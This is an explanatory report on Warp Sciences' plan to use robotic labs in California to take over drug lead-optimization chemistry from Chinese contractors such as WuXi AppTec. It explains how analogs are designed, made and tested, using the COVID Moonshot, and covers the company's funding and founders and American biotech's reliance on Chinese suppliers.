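# Warp Sciences and the plan to move drug-compound synthesis from Chinese contractors to robotic labs in the United States

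## What drug-discovery work does Warp want to bring back, and why does it take so much labor?

Warp Sciences, an American startup led by former OpenAI science head Kevin Weil, is building an automated laboratory to make variants of promising drug molecules for other companies. Drugmakers have long bought this work from Chinese contractors such as WuXi AppTec, and Warp wants to bring it back to the United States. The company launched publicly on October 22, 2026 with $215 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*).

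Warp plans to provide a service for the middle of drug discovery, not to discover drugs itself. The service is for small molecules, which are compounds light enough for chemists to build by ordinary chemical synthesis. Most pills are small-molecule drugs. A small-molecule program usually starts from a target, most often a protein that plays a part in a disease. Researchers search for a hit, which is any compound that affects the target at all. Hits tend to be weak, so chemists improve the best of them until they have a lead, a molecule that acts on the target but is not yet good enough to be a drug. It may dissolve poorly, disappear from the blood within minutes, or damage DNA.

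In lead optimization, chemists fix those faults by making analogs, variants of the lead with one or a few parts of the structure changed, and measuring how each behaves. They continue until one compound is potent, safe and stable enough to develop. That compound, the preclinical candidate, enters formal safety studies in animals and, if it passes, trials in people. *Lead Optimization in Discovery Drug Metabolism and Pharmacokinetics/Case study*, a 2007 account of the practice at the drugmaker Schering-Plough, describes chemists working with biologists and with specialists in how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug.

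In lead optimization, chemists make a few milligrams each of many compounds, most of which never advance past lab testing, whereas a manufacturer makes kilograms or tonnes of one compound by a single optimized route. *Atom-by-Atom Iterative Synthetic Logic* (2025) puts the time process chemists need for this scale-up at one to two years. Warp's announced plan does not extend to manufacturing. In *Warp Sciences bets robotics can onshore drug discovery*, O'Shei (2026) relays a trade-press report of a contract lab in California for making lead-optimization analogs. Even if the plan succeeded completely, finished medicines and their active ingredients would still be made where they are now.

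A drug company can employ its own chemists for this work or hire a contract research organization (CRO), which does research for drug developers for a fee and does not own the drugs. Clients often pay a full-time-equivalent (FTE) rate, the price of one contract scientist's work for a year, so the cost of each compound depends on how many a chemist can finish in that time.

### One turn of the cycle

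In lead optimization, chemists repeat a design-make-test-analyze cycle, in which they choose analogs, synthesize them, measure them, and use the results to choose the next ones. Companies seldom publish the details, but the COVID Moonshot, an open collaboration that set out in March 2020 to find an antiviral pill, published nearly everything. *Open Science Discovery of Potent Non-Covalent SARS-CoV-2 Main Protease Inhibitors* (Boby, Fearon and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually full account of how such a program works. The Moonshot targeted the main protease, an enzyme the coronavirus needs to copy itself.

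The first step is to design molecules. The Moonshot invited anyone to submit designs online and collected more than 18,000. Experienced medicinal chemists chose among them, using software that estimated how tightly each molecule would bind and how hard it would be to make. The consortium ended up with more than 2,400 synthesized compounds, about one for every seven or eight designs.

In the "make" step, a chemist first plans a route on paper, working backward from the desired molecule and breaking one bond at a time until every piece is something a supplier has in stock. The Moonshot's software did this for every submission, using the inventory of Enamine, the Ukrainian CRO that carried out the synthesis. It scored each route by its number of steps and the chance that each step would work. The available building blocks can also shape the design. The team chose one important ring system because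 its building block was in stock, and the resulting compound took a single reaction to make.

Most compounds take more than one reaction. The chemist runs the reactions in order, using the product of one as the starting material for the next, and each needs a suitable solvent, temperature, catalyst and time. A recipe that works for one analog may fail for a similar one. Boby and colleagues tuned two reactions on model compounds, then applied each recipe at tiny scale to a library of 300 building blocks. With amide coupling, among the most dependable reactions in medicinal chemistry, 151 products had yields above 30%. With the Chan-Lam reaction, 29 did. A chemist could probably rescue some of the failures by working on each reaction separately, but that individual attention is what makes the work so labor-intensive.

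When a reaction ends, the flask holds the product along with leftover starting material, spent reagents and by-products. In the workup, the chemist stops the reaction, shakes the mixture with water and an oily solvent so that salts go into one layer and the product into the other, and evaporates the solvent. The chemist then purifies the product, usually by chromatography. The crude material travels down a packed column, different compounds come out at different times, and the chemist collects the portion containing the product. *Antiviral drug discovery and development*, a 2026 review, notes that the field has long regarded purification as the bottleneck of the whole cycle, although newer high-throughput systems have eased it. Some molecules also come in left- and right-handed forms that can act differently in the body. The Moonshot first made such compounds as mixtures, and separated the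 two forms only if the mixture was active.

Before anyone tests the product, the chemist has to confirm that it is the intended molecule. A mass spectrometer measures its molecular weight, and nuclear magnetic resonance shows how its atoms connect. A compound with the wrong structure does more harm than a missing one, because its test results mislead the chemists designing the next round of compounds.

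The first test measures potency. The Moonshot's laboratories mixed each compound with the viral enzyme and a short protein fragment that lights up when the enzyme cuts it. They tested each compound at two concentrations. If it blocked more than half of the enzyme's activity at the higher one, they tested it again in a series of twelve dilutions to find its IC50, the concentration that halves the enzyme's activity. A lower IC50 means a more potent compound.

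Potency is relatively easy to measure. The better compounds also need tests of their solubility and of how fast the body might break them down. The breakdown test uses liver microsomes, which are fragments of liver cells that carry drug-metabolizing enzymes. Early toxicity checks include the Ames test, which shows whether a compound or its breakdown products cause mutations in bacteria, and tests for effects on the heart's ion channels. Tests in infected cells and live animals come later. *Query Matters*, a 2026 paper on choosing which compounds to make next, says that large companies usually get results from their own laboratories within a week and that outside testing can take much longer.

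In the "analyze" step, the team works out which structural change affected which measurement. Unlike most programs, the Moonshot took X-ray images of hundreds of its compounds bound to the enzyme, so its team could see why a change had helped or hurt.

### Repairing a lead: the case of DNDI-6510

The Moonshot's first fragments bound to the enzyme too weakly to slow it measurably. A design that merged several of them reached an IC50 of 23.7 micromolar. Replacing one ring with isoquinoline, a flat double ring containing a nitrogen atom, made the molecule bind more tightly, and stiffening another part of it brought the IC50 to 0.36 micromolar. Further changes produced a lead compound that stopped the virus in cells at concentrations similar to those of nirmatrelvir, the antiviral in Paxlovid.

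The lead had two serious faults. It contained an aminoisoquinoline fragment that the body might release and convert into something that damages DNA, and Ames tests confirmed this suspicion. Liver enzymes also broke the molecule down quickly. *Open-science discovery of DNDI-6510, a compound that addresses genotoxic and metabolic liabilities* (Griffen, Fearon and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team dealt with both faults.

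The team tried three ways to avoid the DNA damage. The first was to attach groups to the isoquinoline that would make the fragment harder to oxidize into its harmful form. Those groups weakened the drug's binding to the enzyme, and the groups that strengthened binding were likely to make oxidation easier. The second was to replace the isoquinoline. Most replacements reduced potency more than threefold, and the one that stayed potent looked likely to turn back into isoquinoline in the body. The third approach, which worked, was to lock the fragment in place by closing a new ring, a spirocyclic lactam, around the bond where the molecule would otherwise break. The locked compounds that the team tested were negative in the Ames test. A version with one more atom in the new ring shifted in the enzyme's pocket and lost much of its potency.

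The new ring reduced potency by a median factor of 2.5 across 28 matched pairs, which are pairs of compounds that differ only in that feature. In ten pairs, it slowed the drug's removal from rats by an average factor of 1.6, which helped but was far from enough.

To fix the metabolic fault, the team mapped where enzymes attacked the molecule and blocked those sites one at a time. Adding a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to oxygen) at one exposed position raised potency 1.7-fold and cut clearance, the rate at which the body removes the drug, by an average factor of 6.3 in rats. Adding chlorine or fluorine elsewhere did not help. At a third position, the chemists tried adding bulk with either a pair of methyl groups or a three-membered ring, which look almost the same when drawn. The ring kept the potency and the methyl groups lost it, possibly because the two groups twist the neighboring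 part of the molecule in opposite directions.

| Fault in the lead | Structural change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a DNA-damaging fragment | New spirocyclic lactam ring | Clean Ames tests; median 2.5-fold loss of potency |
| Enzymes oxidize an exposed carbon | Carbonyl group at that position | Clearance in rats down 6.3-fold; potency up 1.7-fold |
| Enzymes oxidize the isoquinoline | Chlorine or fluorine on the ring | No overall benefit |

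The final compound, DNDI-6510, had a clearance of 16 microliters per minute per milligram of protein in rat liver microsomes, a 38-fold improvement on the lead's 605. But in animal dosing studies, it activated a sensor protein that raises production of drug-metabolizing enzymes, so the drug sped up its own breakdown. The researchers could not keep enough of it in the animals' blood to complete the safety assessment, and they dropped it. The nonprofit Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), which had taken over the project, reports that a backup compound, ASAP-0017445, became a preclinical candidate in 2025, five years after the first designs.

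The chemists who developed ivosidenib, an approved cancer drug, found a similar problem while they were still making analogs, which is the cheapest time to find it. *Mutant Isocitrate Dehydrogenase Inhibitors as Targeted Cancer Therapeutics*, a 2019 review, describes how they put fluorinated rings into an early compound to stop the liver from oxidizing it, then added a pyrimidine ring to restore the potency lost in the first change. Early screening showed that the improved molecule strongly induced a liver enzyme. More polar groups reduced that effect and led to ivosidenib.

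### Why a program needs so many analogs

In both programs, a change that fixed one property disturbed another, and chemists could not predict by how much. This is the main reason they have to make so many compounds. A molecule with four changeable positions and six plausible groups for each has 1,296 possible versions. Because the effects of the changes do not simply add up, the best group at one position may depend on the group at another. Chemists make only some of these versions, but they have to make more each time a new fault appears.

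The amount of work also depends on the starting compound. *Discovery of S-217622, a Noncovalent Oral SARS-CoV-2 3CL Protease Inhibitor Clinical Candidate* (2022) describes how Shionogi's chemists developed the COVID drug ensitrelvir from a hit that already behaved well in the body. They could therefore concentrate on raising its activity, which they increased more than 600-fold. Few teams start with such a favorable compound. *Digital Alchemy*, a 2025 review of machine learning in drug discovery, says that conventional lead optimization can take dozens of cycles.

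Few published sources give the total number of compounds made in a whole drug program. Stanciuc gives "hundreds or thousands" of versions as typical. The Moonshot's count of more than 2,400 fits that range, though it covers several families of molecules and includes the early search as well as lead optimization. *AI‐Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry* (2026), a review, reports that the developers of INS018_055, a drug designed with generative AI, made fewer than 80 compounds, 92% to 98% fewer than in traditional campaigns. That implies roughly 1,000 to 4,000 compounds for a traditional campaign. The review cautions that savings of this size do not yet generalize to other programs, but if they did, each program would need far less of the work that Warp wants to sell.

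Analogs take less labor to make when they can share most of a procedure. If the part that varies is added in the last reaction, a chemist can make a large batch of a common intermediate, divide it, and attach a different piece to each portion. The Moonshot made a set of sulfonamides this way. A change to the core of the molecule can require a new route, as it did for DNDI-6510, whose new ring altered the bonds that the earlier route depended on. *Atom-by-Atom Iterative Synthetic Logic* estimates that medicinal chemists take months to reach a new molecular scaffold of medium complexity.

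This variety is also why so much of the work is still done by hand. Machines have long made peptides and short strands of DNA, because those molecules can be built by repeating a few very reliable reactions. For most other small molecules, according to *Reaction blueprints and logical control flow for parallelized chiral synthesis* (2024), synthesis remains "a highly skilled, mostly manual endeavor".

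### How much chemist time that adds up to

Suppose, for round numbers, that a program needs 300 analogs and a chemist finishes three compounds a week. The work then takes 100 chemist-weeks, or 20 weeks for a team of five. At 50 working weeks a year, the client pays for the equivalent of two full-time chemists (two FTEs) for a year.

*Query Matters* reports that a new compound typically needs at least three reaction steps and averages around six. It describes one day per step as a significant underestimate whenever the chemistry needs working out. Even at one day per step, a chemist making six-step compounds one at a time would finish fewer than one in a five-day week. The assumed rate of three a week therefore implies that the chemist runs several reactions side by side or makes analogs that share most of their route.

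| Assumption | Chemist-weeks for 300 analogs | Weeks for five chemists |
|---|---|---|
| Three finished compounds per chemist per week | 100 | 20 |
| One compound at a time, three one-day steps | 180 | 36 |
| One compound at a time, six one-day steps | 360 | 72 |

These rows leave out failed reactions and the wait for test results. If the team makes the 300 compounds in ten rounds of 30, each round takes two weeks to make at the faster rate and about another week to test. The project then takes about 30 weeks instead of 20, and a client who pays five chemists by the year pays for about 150 chemist-weeks instead of 100. Real teams overlap their rounds to keep the chemists busy, but then they choose some of the next compounds before seeing the last results.

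## What exactly has Warp Sciences said it will build?

Warp has announced a contract laboratory in California where chemists will make and test analogs for paying customers while the company trains robots to take over their bench work. When it launched on October 22, 2026, the company had funding, about 20 employees and some equipment, but had not named any customers. Public information about the plan comes mostly from Weil's press interviews, the founders' posts and an investor's blog.

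### The money

Lightspeed Venture Partners, an American venture capital firm, led the $215 million Series A, usually a startup's first large sale of shares to venture investors. The deal valued Warp at $865 million including the new money, according to company figures that Stanciuc reports, which implies a value of $650 million before the investment. If all the money bought new shares, the investors own just under a quarter of the company.

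Weil had been seeking less money at a lower valuation. Sunil (2026) reported in August, in *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation*, that he wanted a valuation of at least $750 million for a new AI science startup. Nexithon Technologies' *Warp Sciences Raised $215 Million Before It Had a Product* (2026), a commentary on an investment site that cites the data firm Dealroom, puts the sum he was seeking at about $150 million. If the August valuation also included the new money, $65 million of the later $115 million increase was extra cash, and investors had raised their price for the company itself by about $50 million.

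The other venture investors include IVP, Mayfield, Lux Capital, Premji Invest and Menlo Ventures (Ramesh, 2026, *Indian American AI executive leaves Meta to co-found drug discovery startup*). Several technology executives also invested as individuals, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Coinbase chief Brian Armstrong and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, though OpenAI itself is not a named investor.

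Warp has raised more than $10 million per employee, far more than it needs for its current payroll. It has not published a budget, but Nexithon Technologies attributes the size of the funding round to the robotic arms, analytical instruments and data systems that a robotic lab has to buy before it can bill customers.

### The founders

Weil is chief executive. He was OpenAI's chief product officer and later ran its science unit, OpenAI for Science, until he left in April 2026.

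Manohar Paluri, Warp's chief technology officer, spent 14 years at Meta. He joined as a researcher in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and helped set up Meta's AI research lab. He later helped lead the organization behind Llama, Meta's family of language models. He announced his departure in September, a month before Warp's launch. His experience with image and video systems is relevant because Warp intends to train robots partly on video of chemists at work.

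DJ Patil, the chief operating officer, served in the White House as the first US chief data scientist and was a founding executive of the health insurer Devoted Health. The fourth founder, Solomon Reisberg, led medicinal chemistry at the drug developer Terremoto Biosciences (Kumar, 2026, *DJ Patil, Manohar Paluri co-found firm to accelerate drug discovery*). Nexithon Technologies lists him as Warp's chief scientific officer. Reisberg is the only one of the four who came from drug chemistry, although the company's first customers will depend almost entirely on the quality of its chemists.

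Warp has not said how many of its 20 or so employees are chemists. If half are, and each finishes three compounds a week, the rate used in the earlier example, those ten chemists would make 1,500 compounds in a 50-week year, enough for five programs of 300 analogs each. To serve many more customers, Warp would have to hire more chemists or get useful work out of its robots.

### What a customer would buy

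Warp is starting as a preclinical CRO, which means it will sell research done before a drug reaches human trials. Its first service is making and testing analogs for lead optimization. "We're not developing drugs of our own," the company said in a statement that Kumar quotes.

The customers choose which molecules to pursue and keep control of their drug programs. In the design-make-test-analyze cycle, Warp would make and test the molecules, while the customer would design them and analyze the results. If Warp had worked on DNDI-6510, the customer's team would have decided to lock the DNA-damaging fragment in place with a new ring. Warp would have had to find a route to the new structure, then make and test it.

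Warp has been less clear about which tests it will run. It has said only that it will make and test molecules, and "preclinical" covers everything from measuring potency in a plastic plate to months of safety studies in animals. If Warp's lab could measure potency and how liver enzymes break down a compound, it could return the most frequently needed results soon after synthesis. If it had to send compounds elsewhere for those tests, customers would still have to wait for shipping and for another lab's queue.

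The launch reports also do not specify how Warp will charge. Under an FTE rate, the client pays even when a synthesis fails. That rate fits poorly once robots do much of the work, because chemists' time no longer reflects how many compounds are made. Warp could instead charge for each compound delivered, but it would then bear the cost of failures and need to know in advance how often they happen.

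### From chemists to robots

Warp plans to take customers before its robots are ready. Ramesh reports that scientists will work on customer projects first, and will help develop and validate the technology as more of the laboratory becomes automated. Early customers will therefore be buying chemistry done in California, mostly by people.

The chemists will wear cameras and pressure-sensing gloves while they work. The recordings are meant to teach robots to do the same tasks, an approach called imitation learning. It is unclear whether recording had begun by the launch, because Stanciuc says the chemists will make the recordings, while Nexithon Technologies writes as if they already do.

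Robots would then take over the repetitive parts of synthesis and testing. O'Shei describes the planned equipment as robotic workcells, stations where one or more robots carry out a fixed set of tasks. People would supervise and handle exceptions. This later stage is attractive partly because robots could make and test compounds around the clock, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI前科学负责人创办Warp Sciences，融资2.15亿美元* (2026), which relays a report by TechCrunch.

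Accounts differ on how fully the labs will be automated. Stanciuc writes of a "fully automated lab". Navin Chaddha, the managing partner of Mayfield, describes labs "built for increasing automation" in the blog post that Kumar summarizes, and Nexithon Technologies expects people to remain for the cases that robots cannot handle. Robots that weigh powders, run standard reactions and load instruments could save a good deal of labor even if chemists still plan the routes and fix failed reactions. A fully automated lab would also have to handle those failures, which take up much of a chemist's time in lead optimization.

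In the plan, AI would help design experiments as well as control the robots. Ramesh describes an arrangement in which researchers set the questions, robotic systems carry out the AI-assisted experiments, and the results inform the next ones. Since customers choose the molecules, Warp's models would presumably focus on how to make them, proposing routes, reagents and conditions. The company has already bought AI chips, which suggests that it plans to train its own models and not only rent other companies' systems.

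The founders expect experiments to supply data for better AI, better AI to make the lab more capable, and a more capable lab to run more experiments. Starting this cycle depends on human chemists and on customers willing to send them work.

### Weil's two reasons

Weil's first reason concerns AI. According to Stanciuc, Weil told Bloomberg that frontier models, the most capable AI systems, are changing software engineering and mathematics but are not yet having the same effect in this field because it is "so much more experimentally driven". He added, "The models need to see that data."

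A computer can quickly and reliably check a model's output when it is code or a formal proof. To check a synthesis that a model proposes, a chemist has to carry it out, which can take more than a week. Weil wants a lab that produces large numbers of these experimental results. Customers would pay for the experiments, and Warp would get training data from them.

That arrangement needs the customers' consent, and the launch reports do not describe the terms. Video of a chemist's hands shows how to use a pipette or a separating funnel and need not reveal much about the molecule in the flask. Reaction outcomes are more sensitive because they are hard to use fully without recording which structure the customer ordered. Test results are even more sensitive because they show which structural changes improved the drug. Weil told Bloomberg that some drugmakers already worry about sharing sensitive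 data with Chinese contractors. They may also want assurances from Warp, especially since it will serve their competitors and wants to learn from all its projects.

As his second reason, Weil argues that the United States should avoid losing pharma the way it lost solar, drones and manufacturing. In its mission statement, the company also promises to "build the capacity to do it here in America", and 凤凰网 reports that Weil wants to protect drug development from geopolitical risks to its supply chain.

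A lab in California would answer part of that concern, because an American biotech company could continue its lead optimization there if a new law or a trade dispute cut it off from its Chinese chemists. But the lab would need a steady supply of building blocks and reagents, and Warp has not said where it will buy them. If a crucial building block came from a Chinese supplier, the same dispute could stop the work in California.

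The two reasons are independent. A robotic lab could produce data for AI models in any country, and a company could bring chemistry back to the United States by hiring chemists and buying ordinary glassware. Warp combines them because of labor costs. O'Shei notes that American chemists cost more than those overseas, and that automated labs could offset the difference. Nexithon Technologies describes the commercial aim as matching the quality of overseas contractors' work without the premium that small American CROs charge. If the robots fail to lower costs, Warp could still offer domestic chemistry, but it would need customers willing to pay extra.

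### What is in place and what is still undisclosed

The lab is at an early stage. Nexithon Technologies reports that Warp has a site in South San Francisco, and Stanciuc reports that it has bought robotic arms. Having a site and robotic arms does not show that a robot can yet complete a synthesis. The table separates what the company had at launch from what it plans to add and what it has left unstated.

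| Part of the plan | In place at launch | Intended | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Site in South San Francisco | Automated lab for making and testing compounds | Date and final extent of automation |
| Robots | Robotic arms | Round-the-clock synthesis and testing | Tasks they can already do; success rate |
| AI | AI chips | Models trained on recordings and experimental results | Performance of any model; rights to customers' data |
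| Service | About 20 employees | Lead optimization, with chemists doing the early work | Customers, prices, range of tests, compounds made per week |

For outsiders, the most informative missing numbers are the lab's throughput and success rate, and both depend on what Warp counts. In the COVID Moonshot's two trial libraries, for example, only 180 of the 600 reactions gave yields above 30%. A lab could truthfully report that it ran 600 reactions. Even the 180 better products would need purification before most tests. A customer needs to know how many of the compounds it ordered arrived pure, with the right structure and in sufficient quantity, and how long they took.

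The number of compounds a lab makes also doesn't show how difficult the chemistry was. Making 100 amides from a shared intermediate is easier than making 20 compounds by 20 different routes. A fair comparison with a Chinese contractor would require both labs to attempt the same list of target molecules, including some that need new routes, and to report their failures as well as their successes. Warp has published no such comparison.

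The company also has not given a timetable for moving work from chemists to robots, which will determine how long Warp has to run a largely conventional lab at American wages. By early December 2026, no further company announcement had surfaced with these details. O'Shei's post of November 2, one of the latest accounts of the company, still describes the robotic workcells as a plan.

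## Why did American biotech companies send this chemistry to China?

Until its robots can do useful work, Warp will be selling chemistry done by people at American wages, which many American drug companies have stopped buying. From about 2000, they moved much of their synthesis to contractors in China because, according to Stanciuc, the Chinese firms are cheaper and faster. Those contractors have since grown big enough to take a molecule from its first synthesis to factory production, and many small American companies now have no chemistry laboratory of their own.

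### From company laboratories to contractors

In the older arrangement, drugmakers employed their own chemists in laboratories close to the biologists who tested their compounds. Such a department costs about the same whether a year produces three promising leads or none. Large companies found this expense harder to justify as their research returns fell and they approached the "patent cliff", the steep drop in sales when a drug's patents expire and cheaper copies arrive. WuXi AppTec's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives both as reasons why large drugmakers outsource work.

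Ge Li founded the company in 2000 as WuXi PharmaTech. He had studied chemistry at Peking University, earned a doctorate at Columbia University and spent seven years at Pharmacopeia, an American company where he was a founding scientist and director of research. Several people who later ran WuXi with him had also worked for the kind of company it wanted as a customer. Its co-chief executives are now Minzhang Chen, who came from Schering-Plough and Vertex, and Steve Yang, who had held senior research posts at Pfizer and AstraZeneca. They knew how Western drugmakers run chemistry projects, and presumably what would worry a research director about sending one abroad.

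WuXi listed its shares in New York, went private in 2015 and listed again in Shanghai and Hong Kong in 2018. By then it also tested compounds and manufactured drug ingredients. Its revenue nearly doubled from RMB22.9 billion in 2021 to RMB45.5 billion (roughly $6 billion) in 2025. Its Chinese competitor Pharmaron earned about a third as much revenue in 2025, RMB14.1 billion, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*.

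Outsourcing has become normal throughout the industry. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan, whose figures WuXi AppTec cites, estimates that contractors received 51.9% of the world's pharmaceutical research spending in 2024 and expects their share to reach 60% by 2029. The estimate covers every stage of research and contractors in every country, so it does not show how much chemistry went to China.

### What the customers gained

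FTE rates were lower in China than in the United States in the early 2000s, mainly because wages were lower. The size of the gap is hard to document because contractors negotiate their rates privately. A lower rate can shorten a project as well as reduce its cost. In the slowest case worked out earlier, 300 analogs took 360 chemist-weeks, or 72 weeks for a team of five. At half the rate, the same weekly budget would pay for ten chemists, who could finish in 36 weeks at half the total cost. Real projects save less time because chemists have to wait for test results.

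Besides low rates, Chinese contractors could offer enough chemists to do the work, because they could hire from a large pool of chemistry graduates. WuXi delivered more than 420,000 new compounds to customers in 2025. That would take about 2,800 chemists at three compounds per chemist per week, the rate used in the earlier examples, or 8,400 at one a week. WuXi's whole workforce, including factory workers, biologists and office staff, was 33,834 at the end of 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *WuXi AppTec Employees* (2026).

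With that many chemists, a contractor can add several to a project at short notice and take them off when the work slows. It is also more likely to have someone who has already run a particular difficult reaction. WuXi delivers 1,500 compounds in less than a day and a half, as many as ten Warp chemists might make in a year.

One reason was speed. Large teams can make many analogs side by side, and a contractor that also runs the tests does not have to ship each batch to another laboratory. WuXi has separate biology and testing divisions, and both have been automating. WuXi AppTec's *Announcement of the Unaudited Interim Results* (2026) describes a round-the-clock automated system for bioanalysis, the measurement of drugs in samples such as blood. Warp is therefore competing with a company that already uses automation in part of the cycle.

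The value of speed depends on the stage of development. In May 2024, Fierce Pharma reported that companies were willing to pay around $100 million for a voucher that could take four months off a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That is about $25 million a month for a drug almost ready to sell. A month saved in lead optimization is worth much less, since most leads never reach FDA review. But a startup must pay salaries and rent while it waits for compounds, and it may run out of money before it has a result to show investors.

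A chemist cannot start a synthesis until the building blocks arrive. A contractor with suppliers nearby can replace a missing reagent sooner than one that has to import it, and import delays add up over a six-step route.

The published evidence for this advantage is mostly indirect. Pharma Manufacturing's *US biotech leadership at risk as China dominates manufacturing* (2026) reports a survey of 117 senior American industry and academic leaders, who rated China ahead in raw materials and contract manufacturing capacity. They compared the two countries' industries as a whole, not how quickly a research chemist can get 5 grams of an unusual amine.

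WuXi offers to make a compound at every stage of its development. A compound that succeeds in lead optimization soon has to be made in larger amounts, first for animal studies and then for human trials. If the customer changes contractors at that point, the new chemists have to learn the synthesis route, repeat it and find out which steps fail and which impurities form. Staying with WuXi can avoid much of this work. The company calls its approach "follow the molecule".

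In 2025, 310 molecules moved from WuXi's discovery laboratories into development. The company added 839 small molecules to its development and manufacturing pipeline that year, so if all 310 were among them, its discovery customers supplied a little over a third of the additions. By June 2026 the pipeline held 3,731 molecules, including 95 in products already on sale and 94 in phase III, the large trials that usually precede approval.

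### What discovery chemistry is worth to WuXi

The work Warp wants to take over brings in only a small part of WuXi's revenue. WuXi's summary of results does not list discovery chemistry separately, but it does list the other main parts of the chemistry division. Subtracting those from the division's total leaves about RMB5.2 billion for 2025, roughly the most that small-molecule discovery could have earned.

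| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | RMB45.5 billion | RMB28.9 billion |
| Small-molecule development and manufacturing | RMB19.9 billion | RMB15.0 billion |
| Peptides and oligonucleotides (short strands of DNA or RNA) | RMB11.4 billion | RMB7.3 billion |
| Rest of the chemistry division, including discovery | About RMB5.2 billion | About RMB2.7 billion |
| New compounds delivered | More than 420,000 | More than 440,000 in the 12 months to June |

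The remainder was about 11% of total revenue in 2025 and 9% in the first half of 2026. It grew by about 6% year over year in the first half of 2026, while small-molecule development and manufacturing grew by 73%. The number of compounds has hardly changed either. WuXi reported more than 460,000 for 2024, slightly above both later figures.

WuXi can treat discovery partly as a way to win manufacturing orders, which bring in far more money. It tells investors in its reports that discovery "continues to generate downstream opportunities". If it needed to defend its discovery business, it could accept a thin profit on analogs and make up for it on the few molecules that reach manufacturing. Warp's announced plan doesn't include manufacturing, so it would have to make its money on the analogs.

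### Why a company without a laboratory gains most

Suppose a startup has one promising lead and needs five chemists for 30 weeks. To do the work itself, it must rent a suitable building and fit it with fume hoods, solvent storage and waste disposal. It also needs chromatography equipment, a mass spectrometer and access to a nuclear magnetic resonance machine. Then it has to recruit the chemists. All this can take longer than the 30 weeks of chemistry, and the startup has to pay for it before anyone makes a compound.

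If the lead fails in week 20, the startup still has a laboratory and five employees with nothing to work on. A large drugmaker can move its chemists to another program, but a company with only one program has to find a new one or dismiss them. If it had hired a contractor instead, it could end the contract and keep whatever money is left. Failure is common enough to matter a great deal. Even the COVID Moonshot's carefully repaired compound, DNDI-6510, ended in animal studies.

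A startup can therefore consist of a few experienced scientists who choose the molecules and interpret the results, while a contractor does the bench work. Investors can fund experiments from the first month without financing a building. WuXi AppTec says in its annual report that small companies lack the time and capital to build laboratories. It has a commercial interest in this argument, but outside observers agree. The Economist's *America hits Chinese biotech—and its own drugmakers* (2024) describes startups relying on Chinese partners with proven records to save time and money, and warns that losing them could threaten some startups' survival. L.E.K. Consulting concluded in 2024 that a break with Chinese suppliers would hurt biotechs more than established drugmakers.

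### How dependent the companies became

The most widely quoted measure comes from a survey that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), the American industry's main trade association, ran among its members in spring 2024, while Congress was considering the first version of the BIOSECURE Act. BIO received answers from 134 people at 124 companies. Most worked for companies with fewer than 250 employees, and about 19% for companies with more than a thousand. More than 40 respondents already had an approved medicine.

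BIO asked about Chinese contract development and manufacturing organizations (CDMOs), which develop ways to make a drug and then produce it. According to Fierce Pharma, which obtained a copy of the report, BIO's broad definition covered manufacturing as well as developing molecules and proteins, buying raw materials, assessing toxicity, analyzing chemicals and growing cell lines. Reuters' *Trade association survey shows 79% of US biotech companies contract with Chinese* (2024) adds separate figures for work done before and after a drug's approval.

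| What BIO asked about | Respondents' answers |
|---|---|
| Any contract or product involving a Chinese CDMO | 79% had at least one; about 9% had more than 25 |
| Preclinical and clinical services | 74% had contracts with Chinese companies |
| Manufacturing of approved medicines | 30% had contracts with China-linked companies |
| Time to replace a preclinical or clinical supplier | 85% said between six months and six years |
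| Time to replace the maker of a marketed product | 52% said between two and eight years |

Few of the respondents had anything on the market, so the 30% is more significant than it looks. If it refers to all 124 companies, it comes to about 37, which would be most of those with an approved medicine.

None of these percentages measures lead optimization. A company would count toward the 74% whether it buys analogs from WuXi or makes its own and hires a Chinese laboratory only for toxicity studies. The share of American biotechs that send this chemistry to China could be well below 74%, and BIO's published figures don't show what it is.

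The sample is also small and may not be typical. BIO has about 1,200 members worldwide, so roughly one in ten answered, and companies with Chinese contracts had more reason to respond. BIO, which had first opposed the legislation and then supported it, also had an interest in the result. Its chief executive, John Crowley, used the findings to argue for a gradual separation from Chinese suppliers instead of a sudden one, and strong evidence of dependence helped that case.

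BioCentury, a biotech news publisher, got a similar result when it polled executives and investors over three days in March 2024. *Anti-China bills portend massive blow to biotech* reports that 106 of the 141 respondents, or 75%, worked with Chinese CDMOs or genomics companies. As in the other survey, respondents chose whether to take part, so the agreement between the two is weaker support than it appears. Both still suggest that using a Chinese contractor was common among the companies that responded.

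According to WuXi's accounts, American customers provided RMB31.25 billion of its RMB43.42 billion revenue from continuing businesses in 2025, or 72%, up from about 65% in 2024. Their spending rose 34.3%, while spending by European and Chinese customers fell slightly. But the number of compounds WuXi delivered fell that year, and its revenue from peptides and oligonucleotides almost doubled. American companies therefore probably became more dependent on WuXi's factories but used its discovery chemists about as much as before.

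### How hard it is to leave

The switching times in BIO's survey are long partly because a company that changes the manufacturer of a medicine has to run test batches, validate the new process and get regulators' approval. These rules do not apply to analogs, which are made in milligram amounts for research. To switch contractors for lead optimization, a customer needs to find a capable contractor, agree a contract, transfer its recipes and check the first compounds. This should take about six months or less, compared with the survey's range of six months to six years. Warp can therefore win customers more easily than a new manufacturer of medicines could. A customer could send it 20 analogs as a trial while WuXi carried on with the rest.

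Moving one customer is also much easier than moving all of them. BIO's respondents warned that the shortage of alternatives would get worse if many companies had to switch at once. The investment bank Jefferies estimated, according to The Economist, that large Western drugmakers would need at least five years to replace Chinese capacity, almost certainly at higher cost. That estimate covers much more than discovery chemistry, which would face the same problem on a smaller scale. To replace even a tenth of WuXi's 2025 output, other laboratories would need to make another 42,000 compounds a year, which would take 280 more chemists making three compounds a week each.

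### Was it a strategic mistake?

Critics of outsourcing argue that the United States gave up more than routine work. Bollyky, Yadav and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Pharma Choke Point* that the danger in biologics (drugs made in living cells) is "competitive displacement" at every stage from discovery to sales. By their count, Chinese firms hold about 32 of the world's 55 late-stage programs for monoclonal antibodies, a major class of biologics. Companies elsewhere licensed Chinese biotech products in deals worth $137.7 billion in 2025, ten times the 2021 figure.

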